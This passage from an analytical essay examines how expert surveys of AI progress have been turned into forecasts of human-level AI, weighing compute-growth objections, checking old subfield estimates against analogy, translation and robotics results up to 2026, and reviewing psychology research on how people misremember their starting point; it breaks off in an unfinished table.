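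AI Impacts suggests, much as Hanson did, that less experienced researchers may overestimate how significant progress is. But the same survey contains some evidence against this. Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict the dates people gave for machines outperforming humans at every task. If newcomers were simply more excitable about AI, they should have given earlier dates too. They could perhaps still overrate progress in their own area while staying realistic about AI as a whole.

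The two groups may also have been describing different areas, in which case the limit for Omar and Ruth does not apply. Students tend to join areas that are making progress. Someone who began in 2012 had good reason to choose deep learning, but the eight veterans had all chosen their areas by 1996. The question's wording strengthens this effect because it refers to the area a person has worked in longest. A researcher who spent twelve years on planning algorithms and then four on deep learning would answer about planning.

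As in Hanson's survey, the sample also leaves out the veterans' contemporaries who had quit, and nobody knows which way that pushes the result.

The sample also included only eight veterans. The median of eight answers lies halfway between the fourth and the fifth, so it depends mostly on two people. If we treat the eight as a random draw from all such veterans, the range from the second-shortest wait to the second-longest would contain the true median about 93% of the time. The answers were far apart, with one wait of over a thousand years, and the figure of 142 could easily have been 80 or 250. The pattern is better supported, since it also appears in the comparison at ten years, which is based on groups of 38 and 69 people.

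If we accept the 142-year figure anyway, it removes about a third of the 336-year gap between the two surveys' results. That fraction understates how much closer the results become, because small percentage answers translate into very long waits. For somebody with exactly twenty years in an area, 142 years from 2020 corresponds to an answer of 12%, and Hanson's median corresponds to 5%. The different fields, or Hanson's request to use the old definitions, could easily account for this difference of seven percentage points between the two groups of veterans.

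### Later rounds of the survey

AI Impacts asked the question again in 2022 and 2023. The questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) has the same points A, B and C, in a block labelled "HLMI Outside view". (HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence, the survey's name for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.) *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint on the 2023 round, gave only the answers about which half of a career had seen faster progress. The 2025 journal version (Grace and colleagues) added the fractions and reported that the median projection reached human level in 19 years.

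In 2016 the equivalent figure, counted from the year of the survey, was 40 years. The 2016 and 2023 calculations differ in several ways, so the figures don't establish that the wait halved in seven years. In 2023 the researchers excluded only answers below 0 or above 100, so they included people who answered exactly 100%, which shortens the median. They drew on six publication venues instead of two. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years instead of six, which alone would cut the wait from 40 years to 33 if the answer stayed at 13%.

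It is unclear whether the 19 years are the total time from the start of a person's career or the time remaining. The formula that Grace and colleagues print divides a person's years in the area by the percentage covered and multiplies by 100, which gives the total. But they compare the result with forecasts counted from 2023, so perhaps they subtracted the years already worked and didn't mention it. If they did, a typical respondent with five years' experience must have answered about 21%. If they did not, the typical answer was about 26% and the time remaining was nearer 14 years. Either way, respondents were reporting more progress in five years than their predecessors had reported in six.

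Respondents also continued to report acceleration, 56% of them in 2022 and 60% in 2023. Grace and colleagues conclude that AI progress sped up over the respondents' careers and that the 19 years should therefore be an overestimate. This is plausible, given what happened in those years. But a majority of any group might choose the second half because recent results are easier to remember, and we can't tell from the answers whether the field keeps accelerating or respondents always think it has just accelerated.

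For 2022, there is a published figure for acceleration but none for the fractions. The 2025 paper does not cover the 2024 round, so it doesn't show whether the researchers asked the question again. It also does not break down the 19 years by experience, which is the comparison Hanson wanted. Anyone can make that comparison, at least for 2023, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) provides the full set of anonymised responses. The calculation needs only each person's years in the area and percentage. The first thing to check is whether the percentages rise with the years, as they should if Omar and Ruth are both right, or stay flat.

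The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, so it should include many more than eight people with twenty years of experience. It will still underrepresent the most established researchers, since authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

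## The computing-power objection to extending progress in a straight line

All the forecasts so far, from Hanson's 372 years to the 2016 survey's 36, assume that fields will keep progressing at their past average speed. Mark Xu, who interviewed the researcher Carl Shulman and wrote up the argument, asked what else would have to continue for that to happen. Mainly, computing power would have to keep growing, and the longest forecasts require an implausible amount of growth. Xu's first example, however, is about money.

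### A dollar at ten percent

If you put one dollar into an account that grows by 10% a year, you will reach a goal of $10 billion after about 241 years. You pass $1 billion, a tenth of the way, after 217. Applying the survey formula at that point would give a wait of another 1,957 years, but the last nine-tenths take only 24.

You could count tenfold increases instead. Getting from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of them, so on this logarithmic scale a tenth of the way is $10, which you reach after 24 years. Each later tenth also takes 24 years, so the formula gives the right date.

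| Years so far | Balance | Share of the way, in dollars | Forecast wait | Share of the way, in tenfold increases | Forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $10 | 0.0000001% | 24 billion years | 10% | 217 years |
| 121 | $100,000 | 0.001% | 12 million years | 50% | 121 years |
| 217 | $1 billion | 10% | 1,957 years | 90% | 24 years |

The logarithmic scale works here only because the interest rate never changes. If the rate fell to 5%, each tenth would take about twice as long, and the forecasts in the last column would be too short.

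The same change of scale settles the disagreement between Omar and Ruth, whose field doubles its level every five years. Ruth has seen four of the six doublings between her starting point and human level, and Omar has seen one of three. The formula now correctly gives each of them ten more years.

Neither Hanson nor AI Impacts told respondents which scale to use. Someone who counts solved problems is using a linear scale, like measuring the account in dollars, while someone who feels that each advance was as big as the one before may be closer to using a logarithmic scale, which counts tenfold increases. The choice matters even for rough intuitions. In his interview with AI Impacts, Hanson reasoned that a field that has taken many years to get halfway is unlikely to finish in the next five. That reasoning is sound on the logarithmic scale, but measured in dollars, the account is halfway to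 its goal at $5 billion and reaches it seven years later.

Test scores raise the same problem. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index, on which the best models have gained a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Each recent year brought about the same amount of progress on the index, but if progress is measured by computing, the latest year always accounts for about four-fifths of the total.

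### What 372 more years would take

Xu argues against the 372 years by accepting the straight line and following it to a conclusion that he thinks nobody should believe. He starts from the price of a calculation, which had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, and the size of the world economy, which had been growing by 3.5% a year. He assumes that spending on the largest training run, the computation in which a model learns from data, grows only as fast as the economy. This is cautious because AI's share of the economy was also rising.

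Over twenty years, the two trends multiply the computing power available for one training run by about 800. Suppose a field covered 5% of the distance in twenty such years, as Hanson's typical respondent thought. Covering the other 95% at the same speed under the same conditions would take nineteen more successive 800-fold increases.

Xu counts forward from GPT-3, a 2020 language model that took roughly 10²³ operations (single additions or multiplications) to train. He calculated the first two rows below, and the third applies his method to the overall median from the 2016 survey. The powers of ten are rounded down.

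| Years from 2020 | Growth in spending | Fall in the price of computing | Growth in computing | Operations in the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 372 | 10⁵ | 10⁴⁸ | 10⁵³ | 10⁷⁶ |
| 142 | 10² | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁰ | 10⁴³ |
| 36 | 3 | 10⁴ | 10⁵ | 10²⁸ |

The first row is physically out of reach for ordinary computers. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, and all the sunlight that has ever hit the Earth could power only about 10⁵⁵ erasures. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could do about a hundred times more calculations per joule within the current paradigm, and about a million times more as they approach that limit. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could go further. Energy is only part of the price of computing, but if that price fell 10⁴⁸-fold, it would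 no longer cover the electricity.

However, physical impossibility alone doesn't refute the forecast. If AI really needed 10⁷⁶ operations, we should conclude that it will arrive much later than 2392, or never. Xu rejects the requirement because evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error with vastly less computation. Engineers who can plan ahead and have brains to study should not need more than evolution did.

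The 142-year forecast based on the 2016 survey's veterans is harder to dismiss. Xu puts 10⁴³ operations at about the level of evolution, so the forecast implies that deliberate design has no great advantage over natural selection. He calls this "more arguable but still extremely high". His judgement is only as reliable as the comparison with evolution, because nobody knows how much of a billion years of animal evolution a programmer would have to repeat.

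### The training runs of 2026

The 36-year case does not have this problem. According to Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the largest estimated training run, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. The table's figure for the 36-year case, 10²⁸, is about ten times that. The 142-year figure is 10¹⁶ times as large as the GPT-6 Astra run, and the 372-year figure is 10⁴⁹ times as large.

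These estimates are rough. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that even the figures Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the speculative ones by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure, so someone may already have done a larger run. Neither problem matters much, because the gap is sixteen orders of magnitude.

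Computing has also grown much faster than Xu's cautious trends, which imply about a sevenfold increase between 2020 and 2026. The largest training runs grew several thousandfold in that time. If computing grows fivefold a year, developers would reach 10²⁸ operations in 2028 rather than 2056. They will probably have the machines for it. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a single Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so that site could do 10²⁸ in a little over two months.

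The 2016 respondents said nothing about computing, so this does not mean they were predicting human-level AI for 2028. But if their percentages reflect what growing computing power had achieved, the number of years that progress took is a poor guide to when the rest will follow.

Extending recent progress in a straight line for 36 years also assumes that the boom in computing will last. The median respondent in 2016 had worked in the area for six years, and over several years of that decade the computing used in the largest models grew about tenfold a year, partly because companies were spending far more on it. If that growth continued for 36 more years, the largest run would take 10⁵⁹ operations, more than all the sunlight reaching Earth could power. No company can multiply its spending for that long. If the boom ends early, the forecast may be too short instead of too long.

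There are already reasons to expect growth in computing to slow. Developers have increased computing partly by training models for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI argues that training runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and it expected leading developers to reach that length around 2027. Developers could still compensate by using more chips.

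### Whether computing is what matters

A defender of the 372-year estimate can accept all this arithmetic and deny that it is relevant. Perhaps nobody would know how to build human-level AI even with unlimited computing. In that case, computing grew alongside progress without causing much of it, and the 10⁷⁶ operations are a projection of computing growth to 2392 rather than a requirement for AI.

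Forecasters who start from computing power can allow for this. *Bio Anchors*, a well-known forecast of this kind, estimates how many operations it would take to train human-level AI using the ideas of 2020, and then how quickly new ideas will reduce that number. As *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains, the forecast can also assign some probability to no number of operations being enough.

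Some recent progress came without a larger training run, but finding the ideas that reduce computing in the final run can itself take a great deal of computing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI points out that this comparison covers only the final run, and that developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total once experiments are included. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

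Hanson himself has suggested something similar. He was puzzled that algorithms seem to improve about as fast as hardware, although large companies make the hardware and scattered individuals invent most of the algorithms. In one example he quoted, computers became 43 million times faster at a production-planning task over fifteen years, about 1,000-fold from faster processors and 43,000-fold from better algorithms. One explanation he offered is that researchers always have plenty of good ideas but can't explore most of them until the hardware improves. If that is right, it is hard for him to dismiss computing power as irrelevant.

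He also tied AI progress to economic growth more directly when he defended his book about ems, by converting the two to four centuries into doublings of the world economy. At one doubling every fifteen years, three centuries are twenty doublings. If ems arrived after ten doublings and their economy doubled every month, the remaining ten would take ten months. So his "centuries" measure an amount of growth, which would take less time if growth sped up.

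This agrees with only part of Xu's conclusion, namely that human-level AI is many doublings of inputs away. Twenty doublings make the economy about a million times larger, far short of 10⁵³, and Hanson expected hardware to improve more slowly in the coming decades than it had before. He never says how much computing his forecast requires.

Progress can follow a straight line while inputs multiply if returns diminish so steeply that each 800-fold increase in computing adds the same five percentage points. Hanson similarly claims that exponential gains in hardware lead to roughly steady gains in automation. On this view, the experts were already measuring progress in tenfold increases when they answered 5%. The formula would then be legitimate, but the enormous computing requirement would also be real. Xu thinks they were measuring in something more like dollars, so the last few multiplications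 will cover most of the remaining distance.

Apart from the total, his evidence is a comparison with chimpanzees. An AI with a chimpanzee's abilities would probably score well below 90% of human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared after more than 99% of evolution's time had passed, and human brains have less than ten times as much tissue as chimpanzee brains. The last small increase in the input brought a large part of what people would count as progress.

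Hanson explains the same gap differently. In the interview with AI Impacts, he said that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that a few modest improvements let humans start accumulating culture. Brain size would then be the wrong input to measure. But his explanation doesn't support extending progress in a straight line, because a species that takes off after crossing a threshold also makes most of its progress at the end.

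### One answer, four dates

The objection concerns how Hanson and AI Impacts used the experts' answers, and it doesn't show that the answers were wrong. A roboticist who reported 5% in 2012 may have described the previous twenty years accurately. The table keeps the answer fixed at 5% over twenty years, given in 2012, and changes only the assumed pattern of growth.

| Assumed pattern | Progress in the second decade, compared with the first | Years remaining | Date |
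|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed throughout | Equal | 380 | 2392 |
| Level doubles every 20 years | 1.4 times | 68 | 2080 |
| Level doubles every 10 years | 2 times | 39 | 2051 |
| Level doubles every 5 years | 4 times | 21 | 2033 |

The second column shows why the follow-up question about acceleration matters so much. In 2012 Hanson reported noticing no acceleration. He would probably have noticed a fourfold difference between two decades, so the last row looks wrong for the areas he knew. But he could easily have missed a difference of 1.4 times, which by itself brings the date forward by more than three centuries. His report also gives no evidence about whether a field sped up after he answered.

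A fraction therefore can't be used as a forecast without a scale and an assumption about inputs, both of which forecasters can state openly. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate, and plots this against training compute instead of the date. If the relationship in the title holds, going from one-day tasks to one-month tasks (twenty working days) takes about 70 times more compute. That would take less than three years if compute grows fivefold a year, and more than six if it only doubles each year. The title's "kind of" is warranted because newer models also have better algorithms, which account for some of the gain that a plot like this attributes to compute.

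*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) tests the same assumption using OpenAI's past spending on computing and the company's projections to 2030. If growth in computing power slows as expected, AI that succeeds at one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher standards of reliability, which are closer to what an employer would want from a human worker.

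## What happened in the surveyed subfields, judged by their old definitions

Most of the dates projected from Hanson's survey are centuries away, but the same straight-line projections also imply how far each field should have come by now. Melanie Mitchell reported in 2012 that analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years. At that rate, a quarter of a percentage point a year, it should have reached 8.5% by 2026. Here is the same calculation for four of the fields on Hanson's list.

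| Field | Respondent | Answer | Expected by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 8.5% |
| Language | Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 33% |
| Language | Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 15% |
| Robotic grasping | Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Under 1.6% |
| Constraint satisfaction | Faltings, 2013, and Kautz, 2016 | Past human level from the start | No forecast |

A field that is even halfway to human level in 2026 has easily beaten its forecast. Deciding what "human level" was supposed to mean is harder, because Hanson wanted people to judge each field as it was conceived twenty years earlier.

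### Letter strings

Mitchell's field has the best-documented goal of the four, partly because she helped set it. She and Douglas Hofstadter built Copycat, a program that makes analogies between short strings of letters. *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001) starts with an easy problem. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Almost everybody answers ijl, although a literal-minded person could defend ijd. For iijjkk, most people change the last pair and answer iijjll. For mrrjjj, most people answer mrrkkk, but someone who notices that the groups contain one, two and three letters can answer mrrjjjj, which many people find more satisfying.

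The string xyz is more awkward, because z has no next letter in Copycat's alphabet. Many people find the answer wyz insightful. It treats xyz as the mirror image of abc, so the first letter moves back instead of the last one moving forward.

Copycat could already solve a wide range of these problems by the early 1990s, around the start of the period Mitchell was judging, so her 5% can't have been a score on letter strings. She wrote that the project aimed to model the mechanisms of analogy-making in general, and that it used the puzzles to isolate them. Copycat was a long way from that goal. Its makers had built its concepts by hand and had to give it both situations to compare, whereas a person who reads about one war and thinks of another finds the second in memory.

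Later researchers nevertheless used letter strings to test whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave new letter-string problems to GPT-3 and 57 students. GPT-3 did better overall, and it tended to do worse on the same types of problem as the students did. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, disputed that this showed a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. GPT-3's training data might have included similar puzzles from the internet, so they tested it with a scrambled alphabet.

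Suppose the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. If x y l k changes to x y l w, then b f z t should change to b f z n. The rule is the same as in the original puzzle, but knowing the ordinary alphabet no longer helps. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) used 28 scrambled alphabets and several made of symbols. On the simplest problems, across all the alphabets, people got 75% right and GPT-4 got 45%. People did about as well with strange alphabets as with the normal one, but the models did much worse with the strange ones. On the hardest problems, which combined three complications such as reversed order and irrelevant letters, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got about 20%.

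Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that GPT-4 was bad at counting, not at analogies. To find the next letter in a scrambled alphabet, a solver must track positions in a list. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code, it used the code to look up the positions and did about as well as people. Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next letter in a made-up alphabet, which weakens this explanation a little, but finding one neighbour is easier than tracking a whole string.

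The best current models no longer need this defence. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 scrambled-alphabet problems each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the problems that used neighbouring letters and 97% of those that used letters two places apart. People had solved 51.5% of the second kind in an earlier study. The other four models ranged from 91% down to 59% on the first kind, and the weakest, GLM-5.3, fell to about 30% on the second. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion, finding that children and adults easily carried letter-string analogies over to Greek letters and symbols while the language models tested did not. The disagreement may partly reflect this spread between models, but the best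 model is a better guide to what machines can do than a typical one.

The 97% might be inflated because GPT-5.4 could have seen the scrambled alphabet in training. Long and colleagues used only one, and Hodel and West had used the same one in 2023. The large experiments also mark each answer against a single key, so they can't easily include puzzles like xyz, which are interesting because the solver has to choose between defensible answers.

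Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the oldest entries on Hanson's list in an online comment about ten years after the survey began. He tried ten letter-string puzzles on an OpenAI model, which got nine right. In the tenth, a changes to ab, and the solver must say what z changes to. The model answered zb, but Christiano presumed the intended answer was zy. As in the xyz puzzle, the solver reaches the end of the alphabet and has to look at the problem differently. Christiano reasonably called the puzzles more or less solved, but the one failure was on the kind that Copycat's makers cared about most.

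### Getting the right answer for the wrong reason

Mitchell has since moved to a stricter test. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which she co-authored, used puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked solvers to state the rule in words. OpenAI's o3, given the grids as numbers, got 77% right, and people, who saw pictures, got 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% of people's.

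In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the code number of their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but produced the wrong grid. The models did far worse when the puzzles were presented as pictures instead of numbers, and o3 scored 29% at best. All of these models are from 2025, and Beger and colleagues did not test newer ones.

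A similar concern lies behind *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which introduces 1,600 new grid puzzles with ten test grids each. The best freely downloadable model tested got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. That is better than it sounds, because a model with an independent 63% chance on each grid would get all ten right only 1% of the time. The much higher figure suggests that the models had found the rule on some puzzles but not others.

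Analogical reasoning scores lower under the present definition, which requires the right abstraction as well as the right answer, than it does on the puzzles alone. Copycat was always supposed to explain how people see that two situations are alike, so this requirement isn't new, even though it looks like the AI effect. Somebody who says in 2026 that solving letter strings isn't enough is repeating what Mitchell wrote in 2001, when no language model could solve them.

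But this goal has no obvious end point. The Santa Fe Institute's *AI Models of Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy-Making* (2023), a plan for continuing the Copycat work, said that no AI system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike analogies. By then GPT-3 had outscored the students on letter strings. Both statements can be true, but they describe very different amounts of progress in the same field.

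### Translation and the goal it had given up

Language researchers had already changed their goal before the period that Cardie was judging. *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how researchers in the early 1950s expected poor translations and planned for people to correct them. Within a few years, most assumed that machines should translate at least as well as people, with no human help. In the mid-1960s, a committee set up by the American sponsors found that the researchers had failed to meet that standard, and many projects closed.

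By the 1990s the field had gone back to modest aims. Hutchins thought all commercial systems, and probably most future ones, would need people to revise anything meant for publication. Translation programs worked best on a narrow subject or on text written in simplified language for the machine. Kay (1997), in *Machine Translation*, wrote that few informed people still regarded fully automatic, high-quality translation of arbitrary texts as realistic for the foreseeable future. He recommended dividing the work between people and machines.

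This makes "the field as it was conceived twenty years ago" a surprisingly easy standard for translation. The working goal in 1993 was for machines to produce useful drafts in restricted subjects, and an expert who judged by that goal in 2013 could have reported that it was largely met. An expert who remembered the goal of 1960 would have given a much lower figure. Cardie's 20% seems closer to a judgment by the 1960 goal, though Hanson didn't record in his notes how she arrived at it.

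By 2026 the choice matters less, because machines have reached most of the older goal too. People paste contracts, emails and news stories into a chatbot and get fluent translations between major languages within seconds, without simplifying the text first. A demanding publisher may still want a translator to check a novel, and translations are worse for small languages. But what Kay thought unrealistic is now an ordinary consumer product, so 33% seems too low.

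Cardie's own speciality has changed in a similar way. *Empirical Methods in Information Extraction* (Cardie, 1997) surveyed methods for pulling particular facts out of text, such as who bought a company and for how much. One of the main problems was portability, or adapting a system to a new subject. A user can now do this by telling a language model in a sentence which facts to find. The analogy experiments also depend on the ability to follow plain-English instructions, though they don't draw attention to it. Webb and colleagues explained the scrambled alphabet to GPT-4 in plain English, and it followed the instructions. In the 1990s, getting a computer to do that would have been a bigger achievement than getting it to solve the puzzle.

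Progress on understanding stories is less complete. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models matched humans when two analogous stories also looked alike on the surface. When the stories shared a structure but little else, models often did worse than random guessing. That is a real gap in comprehension, although a language researcher in 1993 would have welcomed a system that could attempt the task.

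The present definition also lowers the score for language. Christiano said it was becoming hard to think of a language task on which models were worse than people, and that researchers were instead using language to set harder tasks of other kinds. If a model now fails to manage a month-long project described to it in English, we may count this against its understanding of language. In 1993, people would have counted it as a failure in some other field.

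### Grasping

Robotic grasping is harder to judge because Dollar's entry doesn't list any objects or tasks. The name also covers two rather different abilities. A robot grasps a key when it picks it up from a table, but manipulation, such as turning the key round in its fingers and opening a stiff lock, is much harder.

His forecast is nevertheless easy to test, because it allows almost no progress. Less than 1% in twenty years means less than 0.6% in the twelve years since he answered. If someone had listed 100 handling tasks in 1994, learning even one more of them since 2014 would mean robots had progressed faster than he forecast.

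Christiano found it very hard to believe that the field had covered less than another 10% of the distance in about ten years. Covering 10% in that time would be at least twenty times the speed Dollar had reported. Christiano also thought robots might be roughly at human level in simulation, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a simulated robot can have perfect information about where an object is, and a simulated sponge may not squash like a real one. Properly judging where the field stands in 2026 would require comparing the success rates of real robot hands on unfamiliar objects with those of people doing the same jobs.

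Without such a comparison, the size of the advance is a guess, but it fairly clearly depends on the definition. The score is highest for picking up separate objects and lower for doing whole chores in unfamiliar homes, which is what today's robotics companies want their machines to do. Dollar had also told Hanson that progress was speeding up, so he might not have accepted a forecast that assumed a constant pace.

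### Constraint satisfaction and the wrong yardstick

The fourth field has no forecast to check. Its researchers wanted to solve larger problems faster, not to reach human level, which computers had already far exceeded. AI Impacts lists Kautz's answer as over 100%, but even taken literally, that does not mean that the field has gone beyond its own goal.

For example, once somebody has written down which guests can't sit next to each other, a computer can find a seating plan far faster than a person can. Ten guests can sit in ten chairs in 3,628,800 ways. A person who checked one arrangement a second, without sleeping, would need 42 days to try them all, whereas an ordinary computer could do it in seconds. A sensible person would skip most of the arrangements, but a good program does too.

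The person is much better at knowing that the bride's aunt shouldn't sit beside her ex-husband, which nobody had written down. On this wider task, the score drops from over 100% to something small. Rossi's 10% may have referred to this task.

Language models now do some of this wider task. A user can describe the guests in ordinary sentences, and a model can turn the description into constraints and write a program to solve them. GPT-4 did something similar with the scrambled alphabet when it worked out the analogy itself and used code for the counting. Progress on Rossi's version of the problem may therefore have come mostly from language research, and a survey of constraint specialists could easily have missed it.

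### Which part of the method failed

Christiano concluded that Hanson's method was making terrible predictions across the list. By his account, Hall's answer for computer-assisted training was 1% progress in twenty years, and Christiano thought the field must have advanced by far more than 5% in the next ten. He added that if Hanson repeated the survey, people would give much higher percentages.

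Most of these judgements were quick impressions, and he wasn't neutral, having argued about five years earlier that the survey was uninformative. He also skipped Shanahan's entry because he didn't know what progress in "knowledge representation" meant, and he was unsure what Meese's 5% measured. But he argued that language had advanced by much more than another 20% in ten years, whereas Cardie's answer implies only another 10%. Even if the actual progress was half what he thought, it was still faster than the forecast.

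Cardie and Mitchell may still have judged the past correctly, since they described roughly 1992 to 2013 and later events can't change how much a field achieved in those years. But later events can change our view of how much work remained, which the experts had to guess to give their percentages. If researchers did most of that work in little more than a decade, perhaps there was less of it than the experts supposed.

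To separate these possibilities, suppose analogical reasoning did reach human level in 2026. Hanson's formula would have given the right date only if Mitchell had answered 59% in 2012, because twenty of the thirty-four years had passed by then. Hardly anyone who looked honestly at the programs of 2012 would have said they were more than halfway to human level. An accurate description of past progress would therefore still have produced a bad forecast, so the extrapolation is mostly to blame.

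Assuming steady doubling doesn't solve the problem either. To get from 5% in 2012 to 100% in 2026, a field's level would have to double about every three years and three months. If it had already been doubling at that rate, the second of Mitchell's two decades would have brought about eight times as much progress as the first, but she reported no acceleration. Either the pace changed after she answered, or she had missed something important.

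In analogy research, a change in the pace of progress seems more likely. Language models came from outside the Copycat tradition, and their makers did not need its theory of how concepts work. Mitchell could have been exactly right about her own field and still had no way to foresee the language models that would solve its puzzles.

For language, the experts probably did miss some progress. Kay gave one sentence to a "much more radical approach" from IBM, in which a translation program learned virtually everything it knew from the statistics of existing translations. He then concluded that giving machines a substantial part of human general knowledge seemed unworkable. Today's models acquired much of that knowledge from the statistics of text, so some of the most important progress had already begun in the 1990s but didn't look like progress at the time. If so, Cardie's 20% was too low as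 well as a poor basis for a forecast, though she could hardly have known that in 2013.

Hanson was trying to estimate when machines would be able to do what people do, and they can now solve most of the analogy puzzles. But no one has finished explaining how human concepts work. If that is the goal of analogy research, as in the strictest of the old definitions, then 8.5% might still be about right for 2026.

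## How people misremember their own starting point

An expert who agrees to use the old definition of her field still has to remember what the field was like. When Cardie gave Hanson her estimate of 20% for language, she had no earlier answer to compare her memory with, because nobody had asked her in 1993 where the field stood. Psychologists have made this comparison by asking people to judge their own skills or health before some event, and then asking them afterwards to judge where they had started. Many gave a different answer the second time, and psychologists still disagree about which answer to believe.

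### A course that didn't work

Michael Conway and Michael Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, studied students who had signed up for a study skills course. The students rated their own skills, and Conway and Ross then assigned them at random to the course or a waiting list. Later, both groups tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had taken the course remembered their ratings as lower than they were. Those on the waiting list made no consistent error in either direction, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the difference.

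The students who took the course also reported more improvement and expected better exam results, but their grades were no better than those of students on the waiting list. Months later, the students who had taken the course remembered their grades for that term as higher than they had been.

Ross proposed a general explanation in 1989. People can't replay their past, so they start from how they are now and ask whether they have any reason to think they've changed. The answer depends on their *implicit theory of change*, their unstated beliefs about what changes people and what doesn't. A student who believes that courses work, but still has mediocre study habits after taking one, concludes that those habits must have been terrible before.

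People who believe that little has changed tend to make the opposite error. In a 1987 study by Cathy McFarland and Ross, people whose view of a dating partner had improved tended to remember their earlier opinion as higher than it had been. So experts may exaggerate their field's progress if they believe it has been transformed, and understate it if they believe it has stagnated.

### The then-test

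George Howard and colleagues reached a more favourable view of retrospective judgement in five studies in 1979, which *A Review of the Retrospective Pretest* (Nimon and Allen, 2007) describes in detail. The work began with an Air Force course in communication skills that was supposed to make people less dogmatic, but participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after it than before. In interviews, they said the course had changed their view of how dogmatic they had been to begin with.

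Howard and colleagues repeated the study with two groups. One group rated itself before and after the course and showed no change. The other gave both ratings after the course, first for the present and then for the time before the course. This second rating is called a *then-test*, or retrospective pretest. In the group that used it, 71% reported having become less dogmatic, although both groups rated their present selves similarly.

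By itself this proves little, since Conway and Ross's students also reported an improvement that their grades didn't show. The later studies are more persuasive because Howard and colleagues added outside measures. In one, women who had scored as "highly feminine" on a questionnaire joined groups meant to develop skills stereotyped as masculine, such as assertiveness. Researchers coded the women's spoken responses to eight taped situations before and after. Ordinary before-and-after ratings showed a significant effect of the groups in four of twelve analyses, while then-test ratings showed a significant effect in eight of the twelve. Changes in the spoken responses also correlated more closely with the improvement calculated from the then-test than with the improvement calculated from the ordinary ratings.

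The last study followed students through a semester-long course in helping skills. Each student held a half-hour interview with a volunteer client before and after the course, and judges who rated the interviews found an improvement. The then-test also showed an improvement, but the ordinary ratings did not. Howard and colleagues then asked the students to recall their original ratings. On average, the recalled ratings were almost identical to the originals, but the then-test ratings were clearly different. The students apparently remembered their original ratings and now thought they were wrong.

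Hoogstraten (1985) found the same advantage in *Influence of objective measures on self-reports in a retrospective pretest-posttest design*. In two experiments with 152 Dutch undergraduates, then-test ratings reflected actual improvement more accurately than the usual pretest-posttest comparison did.

### Two explanations of the same ratings

Suppose a trainee named Ines rates her interviewing at 5 out of 10 before a course and at 5 again afterwards. Looking back, she decides she was a 3 at the start.

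Howard's explanation is *response shift*, a change in the trainee's standard. Before the course she didn't know what good interviewing involved, so her first 5 was too generous. She gave both the 3 and the final 5 by the better standard, and she has improved by two points. On Ross's account, her first 5 may have been sound, she hasn't improved, and she arrived at the 3 by assuming the course must have helped.

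In medicine, the same dispute affects whether a treatment appears to work. In *Hi! How are you?*, Norman (2003) compared the two theories as explanations of how patients judge changes in their health. Both can explain Ines's three numbers, but each implies discarding a different number.

In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz divided response shift into three kinds. Each has a counterpart in the survey answers of Vera, the fictional roboticist.

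| Kind of response shift | What changes | How it could affect Vera |
|---|---|---|
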